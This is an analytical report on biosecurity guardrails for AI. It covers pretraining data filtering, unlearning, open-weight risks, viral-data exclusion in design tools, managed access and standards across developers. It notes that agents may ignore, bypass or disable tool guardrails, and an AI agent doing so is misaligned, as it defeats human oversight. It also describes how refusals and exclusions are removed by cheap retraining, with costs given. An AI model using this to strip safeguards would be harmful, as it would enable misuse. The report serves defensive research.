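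Regression tests can catch many of these failures with little effort. After any change, the developer sends the same dangerous and harmless prompts through every product, using an ordinary customer's access. BioTIER's repeated tests found large shifts within two months, so testing only at launch is not enough. Running the 249 prompts in its top tier once through all 15 combinations of Fable version and platform would take 3,735 requests, which software can easily send. A widening difference between platforms would suggest that a filter is outdated or disconnected. Adding prompts from recent incidents would also test how well the filter handles unfamiliar ones.

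Human review of flagged use can get worse even when the software does not change. The age of the oldest unread flag shows whether reviewers are keeping up, but not whether they are reading carefully. A developer can measure that by adding invented cases to the queue and counting how many the reviewers recognise. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards makes this harder by moving much of the queue to customers, who decide how to respond. A customer that never opens its Safety Cases has little effective monitoring, even if the software works. Anthropic would need an agreed way to detect this, and to withdraw access if the customer did not act.

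## Guardrails for language models with public weights

Most of the guardrails described so far work only while the developer, or a partner it trusts, runs the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, or weights. The developer doesn't see requests to copies that others run, so it can't screen them, review records of them or close the accounts of people who misuse the model.

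Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why the usual safeguards fail when a model's weights are public. A developer can publish a classifier along with the model, and some companies will want to use it, but anyone can switch it off. Further training can also remove the model's refusals, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

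The developer also cannot undo a release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. When Casper and colleagues wrote, the model had over three million downloads a month.

A developer can still try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, or make that knowledge hard to restore. If neither works well enough, the remaining choice is to keep the weights private.

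### How a data filter chooses what to remove

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of data filtering for biology. Researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, filtering the training text differently for each model. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology. The questions are fairly harmless in themselves, so the test measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly.

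The filter is a cascade, like the classifiers that screen live traffic. The first stage searches each document for 6,178 scientific terms. To make the list, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract keywords from about 15,000 papers on the target subjects, then dropped terms too common in other biology papers. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two listed terms and go straight into the training data. This stage needs no AI model, so it uses almost no compute.

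The list alone is crude. On a test set made up largely of scientific papers, it caught 98% of the documents on the target subjects, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on those subjects. This isn't surprising, since its terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

A second stage can save some of the harmless documents from removal. It uses a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. This stage splits long documents into chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk belongs to the target subjects. If any chunk scores above 1.05%, the filter removes the whole document. At a threshold of 50%, the two stages would have removed less than 1% of the documents in the main phase of training.

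The researchers could also choose when in training to apply each stage. The models were trained first on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web pages, then on 50 billion tokens from a mixture with many more scientific papers. The table gives the results for three combinations. Guessing would score 25% on either version of the biology test.

| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Biology test, options shown | Biology test, each answer scored separately | General knowledge |
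|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they could not compare the answer options, and roughly ten points better than chance when they could. Some of that margin may come from test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues probably remain.

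Even the most computationally intensive version of the filter added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training. That share should shrink for larger models, because the computation for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation for training also depends on the model's size. For a model ten times larger, trained on the same text, filtering would add less than 0.1%.

Mistakes in filtering training data cost much more to fix than mistakes in a classifier on live traffic. The developer has to decide what counts as dangerous before training starts, and Casper and colleagues warn that it may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long run. It would then have to retrain the model from scratch, whereas it could replace a faulty classifier in days.

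### What happens to ordinary biology

O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of general ability, but a test of history, law and physics would not reveal much about damage to related areas of biology. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined this more directly in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, comparing pairs of models trained with and without material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found that an overly strict filter did most of its damage in chemistry and biology.

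At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in ordinary science. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a more knowledgeable model.

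Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy on test documents does not guarantee that it will filter training data well. They tried six ways of scoring documents. The most accurate on artificial test documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data. When they used it to double-check the documents a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

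Removing only the dangerous parts of a document, rather than the whole document, can preserve more of a model's knowledge of biology. A history book might contain a single dangerous paragraph, and a document filter has to either discard the book or keep the paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) scored each token separately. In one version, the model can read the flagged tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tested the method by trying to remove knowledge of medicine while preserving knowledge of biology.

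Filtering tokens reduced the models' medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did. It also slightly reduced their knowledge of biology, but less than document filtering did. Token filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a 7,000th of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th.

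Replacing medical tokens also helped when Rathi and Radford taught the models to refuse medical questions. The model with replaced tokens refused these questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Medicine may be easier to remove than weapons-related biology. It is a large field with its own vocabulary, whereas the most dangerous biology is a small part of virology and microbiology. Casper and colleagues read existing studies as showing that filters work for whole fields of science but not for narrower topics. If so, a developer that wanted to remove only the top tier of BioTIER might also have to remove a good deal of useful virology.

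Filtering training data might work better if it were better targeted. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates how much each token in the training data contributed to a model's answers about biosecurity. Filtering by those estimates raised the model's error about 21 times as much as filtering at random. The method could find influential passages that don't look dangerous, but the published test is a small case study.

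### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

Unlearning, the older alternative to filtering, is meant to remove unwanted knowledge after training. One common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activations on the unwanted subject while trying to preserve those on other subjects. Unlearning is attractive because developers don't have to retrain the model and can use it against dangers that nobody foresaw.

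O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid earlier unlearning methods. In their own tests, a related method called circuit breaking quickly wore off even when they trained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore undo the protection by accident. These methods probably wear off because they mostly suppress the knowledge and leave it in the weights. In *Unlearning Imperative*, a review of the wider field mostly concerned with private data, Kang, Bui and colleagues (2025) similarly found that robust and verifiable unlearning was still unsolved.

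In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering worked much better than unlearning. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods did. Training on Wikipedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge.

That is a large improvement on a weak record. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP test and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000 to make. But they say nobody has studied that obstacle well.

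The main experiments of 2026 used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, and one of them makes filtering look much less durable. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as the subject to remove. Besides filtering documents, they tried suppressing the subject during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reversed step, which made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows the results for models of about one billion parameters. The first two columns give the increase in loss compared with an unfiltered model. Loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer.

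| Method | Added loss, medicine | Added loss, biology | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression was the most selective method. It raised loss in biology by about a seventh as much as in medicine, compared with about a third for either kind of filtering. Undoing it also took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone, up from three times in the smallest models. Unlearning greatly increased loss at first, but it added hardly any durability.

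The absolute numbers are much less encouraging. The 100,000 tokens that undid document filtering are about the length of one novel, and two million tokens are about the length of twenty. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens without fully restoring the lost knowledge.

The two studies' results probably differ so much because they measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the knowledge as restored once the filtered model predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered one did. A model can probably learn the style and vocabulary of a field long before it learns many facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge, which seems closer to what matters for misuse. Their models were also larger and their subject narrower. Until somebody runs both tests on the same model, a claim that a filter "resists" a certain number of tokens means little unless it specifies the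 test used.

### When the user supplies the knowledge

A filtered model may still be able to use a fact it lacks if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models answered them well. Filtering therefore offers little protection when the model can search the web or read papers that the user provides.

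Circuit breaking helped here because it made the model worse at using such material, even when the supplied text contained the answer. The two methods complement each other, but no combination of them withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for single facts but less so for a capable model that can read many papers, notice which details matter and correct a user's mistakes. A novice with the same papers could not do that. The models O'Brien and colleagues used were too weak to test this difference.

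### What open-weight developers report

OpenAI says it filtered the training data for gpt-oss, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (model documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). However, Casper and colleagues report that a later technical study by OpenAI researchers found the filtering ineffective. This is the least encouraging result so far and the most relevant to current models, because the gpt-oss models are far larger than any in the public experiments. The failure may reflect how OpenAI filtered the data rather than a limit of the method, but outsiders can't tell because developers seldom disclose how much data they removed.

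Google, Meta and Anthropic had also mentioned filtering harmful content by August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about training data, partly because of competition and copyright.

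*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from Switzerland, is more open about its testing. The developers removed the refusals from some versions and examined them. Those versions produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but the developers judged that no recipe was enough to make a weapon at home or added anything to what was already on the web.

They left biological weapons out of the exercise because they assumed an attacker working at home, without the specialised equipment, and regarded such tests as less important for a medium-sized model than for a frontier one. The omission is defensible for a model well below the frontier, but the assumption does not cover an attacker with access to a laboratory, the kind of person OpenAI's experts worried about in 2025.

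Epoch AI's 2025 survey, now more than a year old, found nothing on biological testing from three larger open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

### Four months of protection

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Estimates from a year or two earlier had put the gap at six to twelve months.

Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of ability in January, with guardrails that never fail, and an open model reaches the same level in May. From then on, an attacker can use the open model without filters or monitoring. Someone planning a two-year project would lose at most four months by waiting. Blocking a request on the closed model therefore prevents much less harm after May, while false alarms still block legitimate requests from biologists who use that model.

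This weakens the case for very strict guardrails on older closed models, but it doesn't make guardrails pointless. Closed models keep improving, so the newest one always has abilities that no downloadable model has yet. Guardrails restrict access to the most dangerous abilities at any given time if danger grows steadily with ability, but they only postpone the danger if it comes mainly from crossing one threshold.

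The delay still gives time to improve other defences, such as DNA-synthesis screening, and lets developers get new tools to vaccine researchers first. Many would-be attackers may also lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves. But the most determined ones switch models, as did the operator of the platform that Anthropic shut down.

The four-month figure describes open models in general, and the gap between open and closed models in biology could be shorter or longer. If open-weight developers filtered their training data effectively, the gap would be longer and guardrails on closed models would be more useful. Closed developers therefore have a practical reason to publish filtering methods that open-weight developers could use.

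### Whether to release the weights

Open weights benefit science. Outside researchers can examine how a model works and test its safety without the developer's permission, as they did when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Openness also keeps a few companies from controlling who may use the technology. A laboratory that can't send confidential data to a cloud service can run an open model on its own computers, and so can a researcher who has no institution through which to apply for trusted access. A broad filter on training data would remove some of the biological knowledge that these scientists need.

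*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, points out that developers can also use filtering to remove historical events or viewpoints from training data. A model cannot discuss what it never learned unless somebody trains it further or supplies the missing information. Users would also find the gap hard to notice. A developer could partly address this concern by publishing a description of what it removed, though it could not safely publish the documents themselves.

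The argument against releasing a model's weights is mainly that release is irreversible, whereas a developer that wrongly withholds a model can still release it later. The strength of this argument depends on which models are already available. Release adds little danger if ten other available models are at least as capable, but it could add a great deal if the model is the first to cross a capability threshold.

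Before deciding whether to release a model's weights, a developer can attack the model itself. The developer removes a copy's refusals, trains the copy further on relevant material and gives it search tools, as a capable attacker might, then compares it with the strongest model already public. Casper and colleagues consider tests of modified models necessary for judging the risks of release, because tests of the original include guardrails that users can remove.

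If a developer compares each model only with the last one, however, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. Ten releases that each scored two points higher on a test of hazardous capabilities would together add 20 points, though no single increase would look alarming. The developer therefore also needs a fixed limit above which it will not release the weights, whatever its rivals have done. It should set that limit with some margin, since O'Brien and colleagues caution that such attacks show only the least that a model could be made to do; somebody may find a better method a year after the release.

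Casper and colleagues also suggest releasing a model in stages. The developer could first offer the model through its own service, with classifiers and monitoring, and publish the weights later if it finds no serious misuse. But a few months of observation would use up most of a four-month lead, and a rival that skipped the trial could publish an equally capable model first.

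## Guardrails for specialised biological design tools

A guardrail has much less information to use in a design tool than in a chatbot. People describe their requests to a language model in words, which a classifier can check for signs of intent. A design tool usually takes a genetic sequence or a protein structure and returns another sequence, a structure or a score. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could enter the same viral sequence. The tool also cannot explain a refusal or offer a safer partial answer.

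A few large companies build the leading language models, whereas universities build most of the publicly documented design tools. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. About 58% came with open code for running them and 46% with their training data, while 3.8% were available only through a programming interface. Academic groups publish code and data so that others can check their work and build on it. But once a tool is released this way, its developer cannot screen or monitor its use, as is also true of open-weight language models.

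Design tools can also be small, which makes them hard to regulate by size. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report biological models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, compares two tools with that limit. AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, exceeded it at 1.38 × 10²³ operations. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, took about a 650th as many, so the order would not have covered it, although Rivera thinks the ability to design new proteins could be the more hazardous. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* also treats as an open question whether computing power is a good guide to the risk of such tools.

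### How many tools have guardrails

To build its database, Epoch AI searched academic databases and preprint servers, which produced roughly 34,000 candidate papers. Language models discarded the irrelevant papers and extracted details from the rest, and researchers then checked by hand every model that appeared to have a safeguard. Only 3.2% of the models had one, and more than half of those were frontier language models, which the database also includes. Among the other models, 1.4%, or about 17, had a safeguard. Epoch AI's percentages imply that 11 of these had a safety technique applied after training, six were trained on filtered data, and one filtered requests or results while in use.

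An earlier Epoch AI count, published in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), similarly found safeguards on fewer than 3% of over 360 models. Comparing the two counts reveals little about any trend, because the earlier one favoured models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact.

The true share of tools with safeguards may be somewhat higher than 1.4%. Epoch AI's manual check would catch safeguards that the software had wrongly recorded, but not ones it had overlooked, and few drug companies publish their in-house models. But Epoch AI did not assess whether any of the safeguards worked. Many of these tools may not need safeguards. A model that helps make a detergent enzyme more stable is unlikely to contribute to a pandemic, so the overall share matters less than how developers treat the riskiest tools.

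For their Global Risk Index, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience identified 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogens' properties, and chose 57 state-of-the-art ones to assess (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). A review article, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), puts the total number of tools at 1,107. The researchers gave each of the 57 tools a combined score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 were rated "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they warranted a closer look.

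In the review, eight of the 13 tools in the highest-risk (Red) group, or 61.5%, were fully open source. Reclassifying a single tool would change that figure by almost eight percentage points. Availability also seems to have counted towards the combined score, which would make open tools more likely to be rated Red.

A second result from the index avoids that problem. There was no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was. If developers had been holding back their most dangerous work, the riskier tools would have been harder to get. Most developers apparently decide how much to publish for other reasons.

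### Leaving viruses out of the training data

A developer that wants to publish its model's weights can still leave dangerous material out of the training data, as some developers of language models do with text. The best-known example is Evo 2, an Arc Institute model trained on genomes from across all forms of life. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi). The developers of the protein model ESM3 removed viral proteins and other potentially worrying sequences from the training data for its open version.

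Both exclusions worked as the developers intended, at least at first, making the models noticeably worse at tasks involving the excluded viruses. Rivera reports that the open version of ESM3 and the original Evo, which had a similar exclusion, lost little general performance. This is a better trade-off than text filtering usually achieves, perhaps because a virus's genome is easier to identify and remove than a dangerous idea in a scientific paper. But vaccine researchers lose a useful tool.

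The protection lasts only until someone trains the model on the excluded data. Rivera notes that others had trained the original Evo on the excluded kind of genome shortly after its release. In 2025, Black and colleagues did the same with Evo 2. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a paper with some of the same authors, reports that the retrained model got better at predicting unseen sequences from viruses that infect humans, and at predicting which variants of one virus would escape immunity.

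In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) measured how much ability came back and how much computing it took. They tested a seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 with their BioRiskEval tests, which measure how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence.

To test sequence prediction, the researchers retrained the model on some members of a viral group and tested it on a member they had held back. When the held-back virus was a species from the same genus (a group of closely related species), the model soon predicted its sequences as well as harmless ones. This took 0.72 hours on one high-end processor, which would cost less than $4 at an assumed $5 an hour. Recovery was much harder when they held back a whole genus. In one viral family, the model's average perplexity, a measure of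 how badly it predicts a sequence, fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless sequences. In the other family, perplexity did not fall significantly.

Wei and colleagues also compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. Retraining raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. This took 28.9 processor-hours, or about $145 at the same price. The model had kept some of the ability even without retraining. Using its internal activations, Wei and colleagues could predict mutation effects and virulence about as well as with a model that had no exclusion, though the virulence test had only 369 records.

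This is strong evidence that exclusion can be undone with few resources, but much weaker evidence that the restored model is dangerous. The correlation of 0.164 is low and close to the score of ESM-2, an older protein model whose developers never excluded viruses, so the exclusion had withheld little capability on this test. Ranking known mutations also falls far short of designing a working virus.

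Excluding one dangerous species from a model's training data while keeping its close relatives offers almost no protection, since the model can learn most of what it needs from the relatives. Excluding a whole branch of related viruses, such as a genus, should protect for longer, but only against someone who cannot get the missing sequences. Wei and colleagues downloaded more than ten million distinct sequences of human viruses from a public repository for their tests.

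### Screening the target of a design

Another option is to check the user's input. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has built an early version of such a check for tools that design "binders", proteins that attach to other proteins. The user has to tell the tool which protein the design should attach to. That choice gives some idea of what the design could do, since many medicines and toxins work by attaching to a protein in the body.

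Yassif, Teran and Palmer, in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, explain how the check works. A protein language model, which learns from protein sequences as a chatbot learns from text, converts the target's sequence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Proteins with similar functions tend to get similar embeddings, even when their sequences look quite different. The check uses these embeddings to recognise targets listed in a database of proteins that could be harmful to bind.

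A simpler check would compare the finished design with known toxins and pathogens, letter by letter, as DNA-synthesis companies do with orders. This works when someone copies a natural toxin or pathogen, but a design tool can invent a protein that works like a toxin and resembles nothing in any database. The design's target is much easier to recognise, because it is usually a natural protein that biologists have already studied. Comparing sequences still has some value. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) mentions recent tests in which upgraded screening software caught some dangerous sequences that AI had rewritten or that arrived in fragments, though the software's developers will have to keep updating it.

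Yassif and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and give no error rates. False alarms could be common, because a drug and a poison may act on the same protein, as captopril and snake venom do. A check that flagged every target whose disruption could kill someone would flag much of the pharmaceutical industry's work.

A developer could measure the error rates by running the check on the targets of a few hundred recently published medicines and counting how many it flags. The developer would also need a private set of harmful targets that are missing from the database, because a check that recognises only the database's entries would be little better than a list.

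Even with low error rates, the check would cover only part of the field. It does not apply to models that write genomes or predict the effects of mutations, because there is no binding target to examine. And if the developer publishes the tool's code, a user can delete the check. Yassif and colleagues suggest combining the check with programmes that vet users, such as one that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is developing.

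### Managed access and who would pay for it

Under managed access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their main models, and lets people use it through a website or programming interface. An earlier NTI report described a range of such arrangements between fully open and fully closed.

NTI's later *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) combines risk levels, tiers of access, and practices for verifying that users are legitimate. A developer would judge how much harm its tool could do, then choose a matching form of access, then decide what proof to ask users for. For example, a laboratory might let anyone download an enzyme model but require a registered account for a general protein design tool. It might reserve a model that predicts immune escape for researchers whose institutions vouch for them, much as OpenAI does with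 its language models for biologists.

Rivera's white paper makes the most detailed case against doing this now. Its main objection is cost. An academic group would have to pay for servers, build the interface and maintain it for years, probably with no extra money or staff. The group would also have to decide which strangers to trust, and biologists have no training in that.

Restricted tools are also less useful. Scientists often retrain a model on their own data or connect it to other software, and they need the weights and code to do either. AlphaFold 3's developers published it in *Nature* without the code and initially limited users to ten jobs a day. A group of researchers protested in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had been unable to examine the code. They also expected others to waste effort rebuilding the model, as researchers had already done by recreating AlphaFold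 2 as the open-source OpenFold. Rebuilding also weakens security, because a restriction on one tool works only until somebody publishes an equivalent.

Rivera also objects that nobody has given developers a clear threat model, meaning an account of who might misuse a tool, for what, and what else they would need. Without one, a developer can't tell which tools to restrict or whom to keep out. Some protein designers go further and argue that a design on a computer is not a hazard until someone makes the molecule, and that finding a design that works takes a lot of laboratory testing. Rivera agrees that this is true of current tools. But as designs become more reliable, an attacker will need less testing, and it is better to stop a threat at the design stage than to wait until someone has made the molecule.

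The white paper suggests that US national laboratories, which already have large computers and experience with classified work, could host high-risk models for groups that cannot afford to. If hosting one tool cost $100,000 a year (an invented figure), most university groups could not pay, but a government could host all 13 of the index's Red tools for $1.3 million a year. The cost objection therefore applies mainly to making each group run its own service. For the eight Red tools that are already fully open, hosting would help only with later versions, since anyone may have kept a copy.

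The objection that threat models are lacking is harder to answer. Pannu and colleagues have listed the capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, and the Global Risk Index has scored particular tools, so a developer in 2026 has more guidance than the objection implies. But neither explains how an attacker would get from a tool's output to a working weapon, or how much the tool would shorten the work. Steph Guerra of RAND said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed", though she considers open tools and data more worrying than proprietary ones.

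Rivera concludes that managed access is probably wrong for current tools but may suit some that appear in the near to medium term. That seems right for the great majority of tools, but less so for a new tool that resembles one of the 13, because its release could not be undone.

### Restricting the data instead

If anyone with the right data can retrain an open model, it may be easier to control the data than the model. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it:

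| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and crossing between species, in viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, in viruses from families likely to infect humans |
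| BDL-4 | How variants become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics |

BDL-0 data would carry no restrictions, and the controls would get stricter at each higher level. Some of the proposed controls are ordinary computer security, such as hardware keys, access logs, and daily download limits for each user. Others are more experimental. A data provider could plant decoy records that no legitimate project should need, so that opening one raises an alarm, or hide a watermark in the data to trace a leak. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that a watermark is hard to preserve once people edit the sequences.

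One recommendation for especially sensitive data is to keep it in a trusted research environment. An approved scientist sends code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. If the scientist trains a model on highly hazardous data, the model's weights also stay inside. Health researchers in England and the United States already analyse patient records this way, but these systems have not had to support large AI training runs, which might need special computing clusters.

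This approach would let most tools stay open. If the data needed to restore a dangerous ability is hard to get, publishing a model that lacks the ability is less risky, and its developers don't have to run a service or vet anyone. Even Rivera, who opposes managed access for current tools, supports tiered controls on a narrow set of high-consequence data. The white paper's example is an American health-research programme in which scientists complete screening and training once instead of applying for each project.

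The proposal covers only newly created data, because nobody can recall what is already public. That leaves little to protect at BDL-1, since anyone can download millions of viral sequences. The higher levels look more promising because they mostly concern laboratory measurements of what a virus does, which are expensive to produce and therefore hard for an attacker to replace. Vaccine developers need the same measurements, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak.

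All of this assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements to learn the most dangerous abilities, which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. Several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if larger models could learn the other dangerous abilities the same way, the levels would need revising.

*We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that, across the field, it is unclear what makes these models improve, how far an ability learned from one group of organisms carries over to another, and how safeguards should work. If a model could learn about dangerous viruses from their distant relatives, restricting viral data might achieve little. Wei and colleagues found that ability carried over poorly between genera, which is mildly reassuring, but their results come from one model and two viral families.

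Developers of design tools have produced little evidence of their own. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's database have a documented risk assessment, and most of those are frontier language models. Only about a dozen are specialised tools. Some of the missing experiments are not very expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a useful design for one. The researchers trained protein models of eight million to three billion parameters on filtered data. The exclusions ranged from all viral proteins and their relatives to only those of human-infecting viruses. The researchers then measured what it took to restore the lost ability. An experiment like this can show whether a broader exclusion adds enough protection to justify removing the extra biological data.

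### When an AI agent operates the tool

Design tools are hard to use, which has been an accidental guardrail. A user has to choose the right tool, install it, format the input correctly, and judge whether the output is meaningful. Many tools require typed commands and custom scripts, and useful work often takes several tools in sequence. A beginner could download all 13 Red tools and produce nothing useful with them.

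General AI agents may remove much of that difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that agents could select tools for a non-expert, run them, fix errors and interpret the results. The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could already carry out initial interactions with such tools. Getting a tool to run is much easier than producing a design that works in a laboratory, and Lee and colleagues call for targeted tests of agents' design abilities. Their finding still weakens the argument that a tool is safe because only specialists can operate it.

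Agents could also weaken deliberate restrictions. The Forum expects that they may increasingly be able to approximate parts of a restricted tool from published papers, public data and open software, or help someone restore an ability its developers filtered out. Recreating AlphaFold 2 took a team of specialists. If an agent could do most of such a project, managed access would protect a tool for less time, and a laboratory would have less reason to pay for it.

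The Forum also doubts that guardrails built into individual tools will be enough, because recent experiments suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. It wants guardrails in the agent and the surrounding software as well, with extra authorisation, record-keeping and human review for the riskiest work. Developers would have to monitor agents differently from chatbots, because the warning sign may be a series of steps, such as downloading a dataset, retraining a model on it and running that model many times.

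In one respect, though, agents make the problem easier. Someone who asks an agent to run a design tool has to describe the goal in words, which they wouldn't have to do if they ran the tool themselves. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the company can screen that description with classifiers and close the account. A beginner who depends on the agent can't easily avoid this screening by using the tool directly, but an expert can. Anyone with an open-weight agent good enough to do the same work can also avoid it.

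## Agreeing on standards across developers

Each developer pays for its own guardrails, but an attacker can choose whichever model has the weakest ones. Marshall and colleagues found that models' refusal rates for dangerous prompts ranged from under 6% to over 96%. A strict filter protects the public much less if another company offers an equally capable model without one.

### Why one company's filter is not enough

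Suppose that two firms, A and B, sell equally capable models, and that a good biology filter costs each firm $10 million a year in computing, staff and lost customers. If either model lacks a filter, attackers use that one, and the expected harm is $200 million a year. If both have filters, the expected harm is $20 million. Each firm bears a tenth of the harm itself, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. With these invented figures, the firms' yearly costs in millions of dollars are:

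| | B has a filter | B has no filter |
|---|---|---|
| A has a filter | A 12, B 12 | A 30, B 20 |
| A has no filter | A 20, B 30 | A 20, B 20 |

Firm A saves $8 million by having a filter if firm B has one too, but if B has none, A's filter costs $10 million and prevents nothing. Each firm does best by copying the other, so both may go without filters even though both would be better off with them. An agreement would solve this if each firm could check that the other was keeping to it.

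An agreement is less likely to hold if the firms bear less of the harm. If each firm bears 3% of the harm and its rival has a filter, it pays $10.6 million with its own filter and $6 million without one. The break-even share is about 5.6%, which is the $10 million cost of a filter divided by the $180 million of harm that the second filter prevents. Below that share, each firm saves money by dropping its filter whatever the other does, so something else, such as a law or pressure from large customers, has to keep the filters in place. The share that real developers bear is probably small, because a pandemic could do far more damage than any company could pay for.

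The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because one developer's filter would still stop some attackers who would not bother to switch models. Some companies also accept the cost of filtering without an agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recently answered a critic with a list of the company's costly choices, including its aggressive biology filtering.

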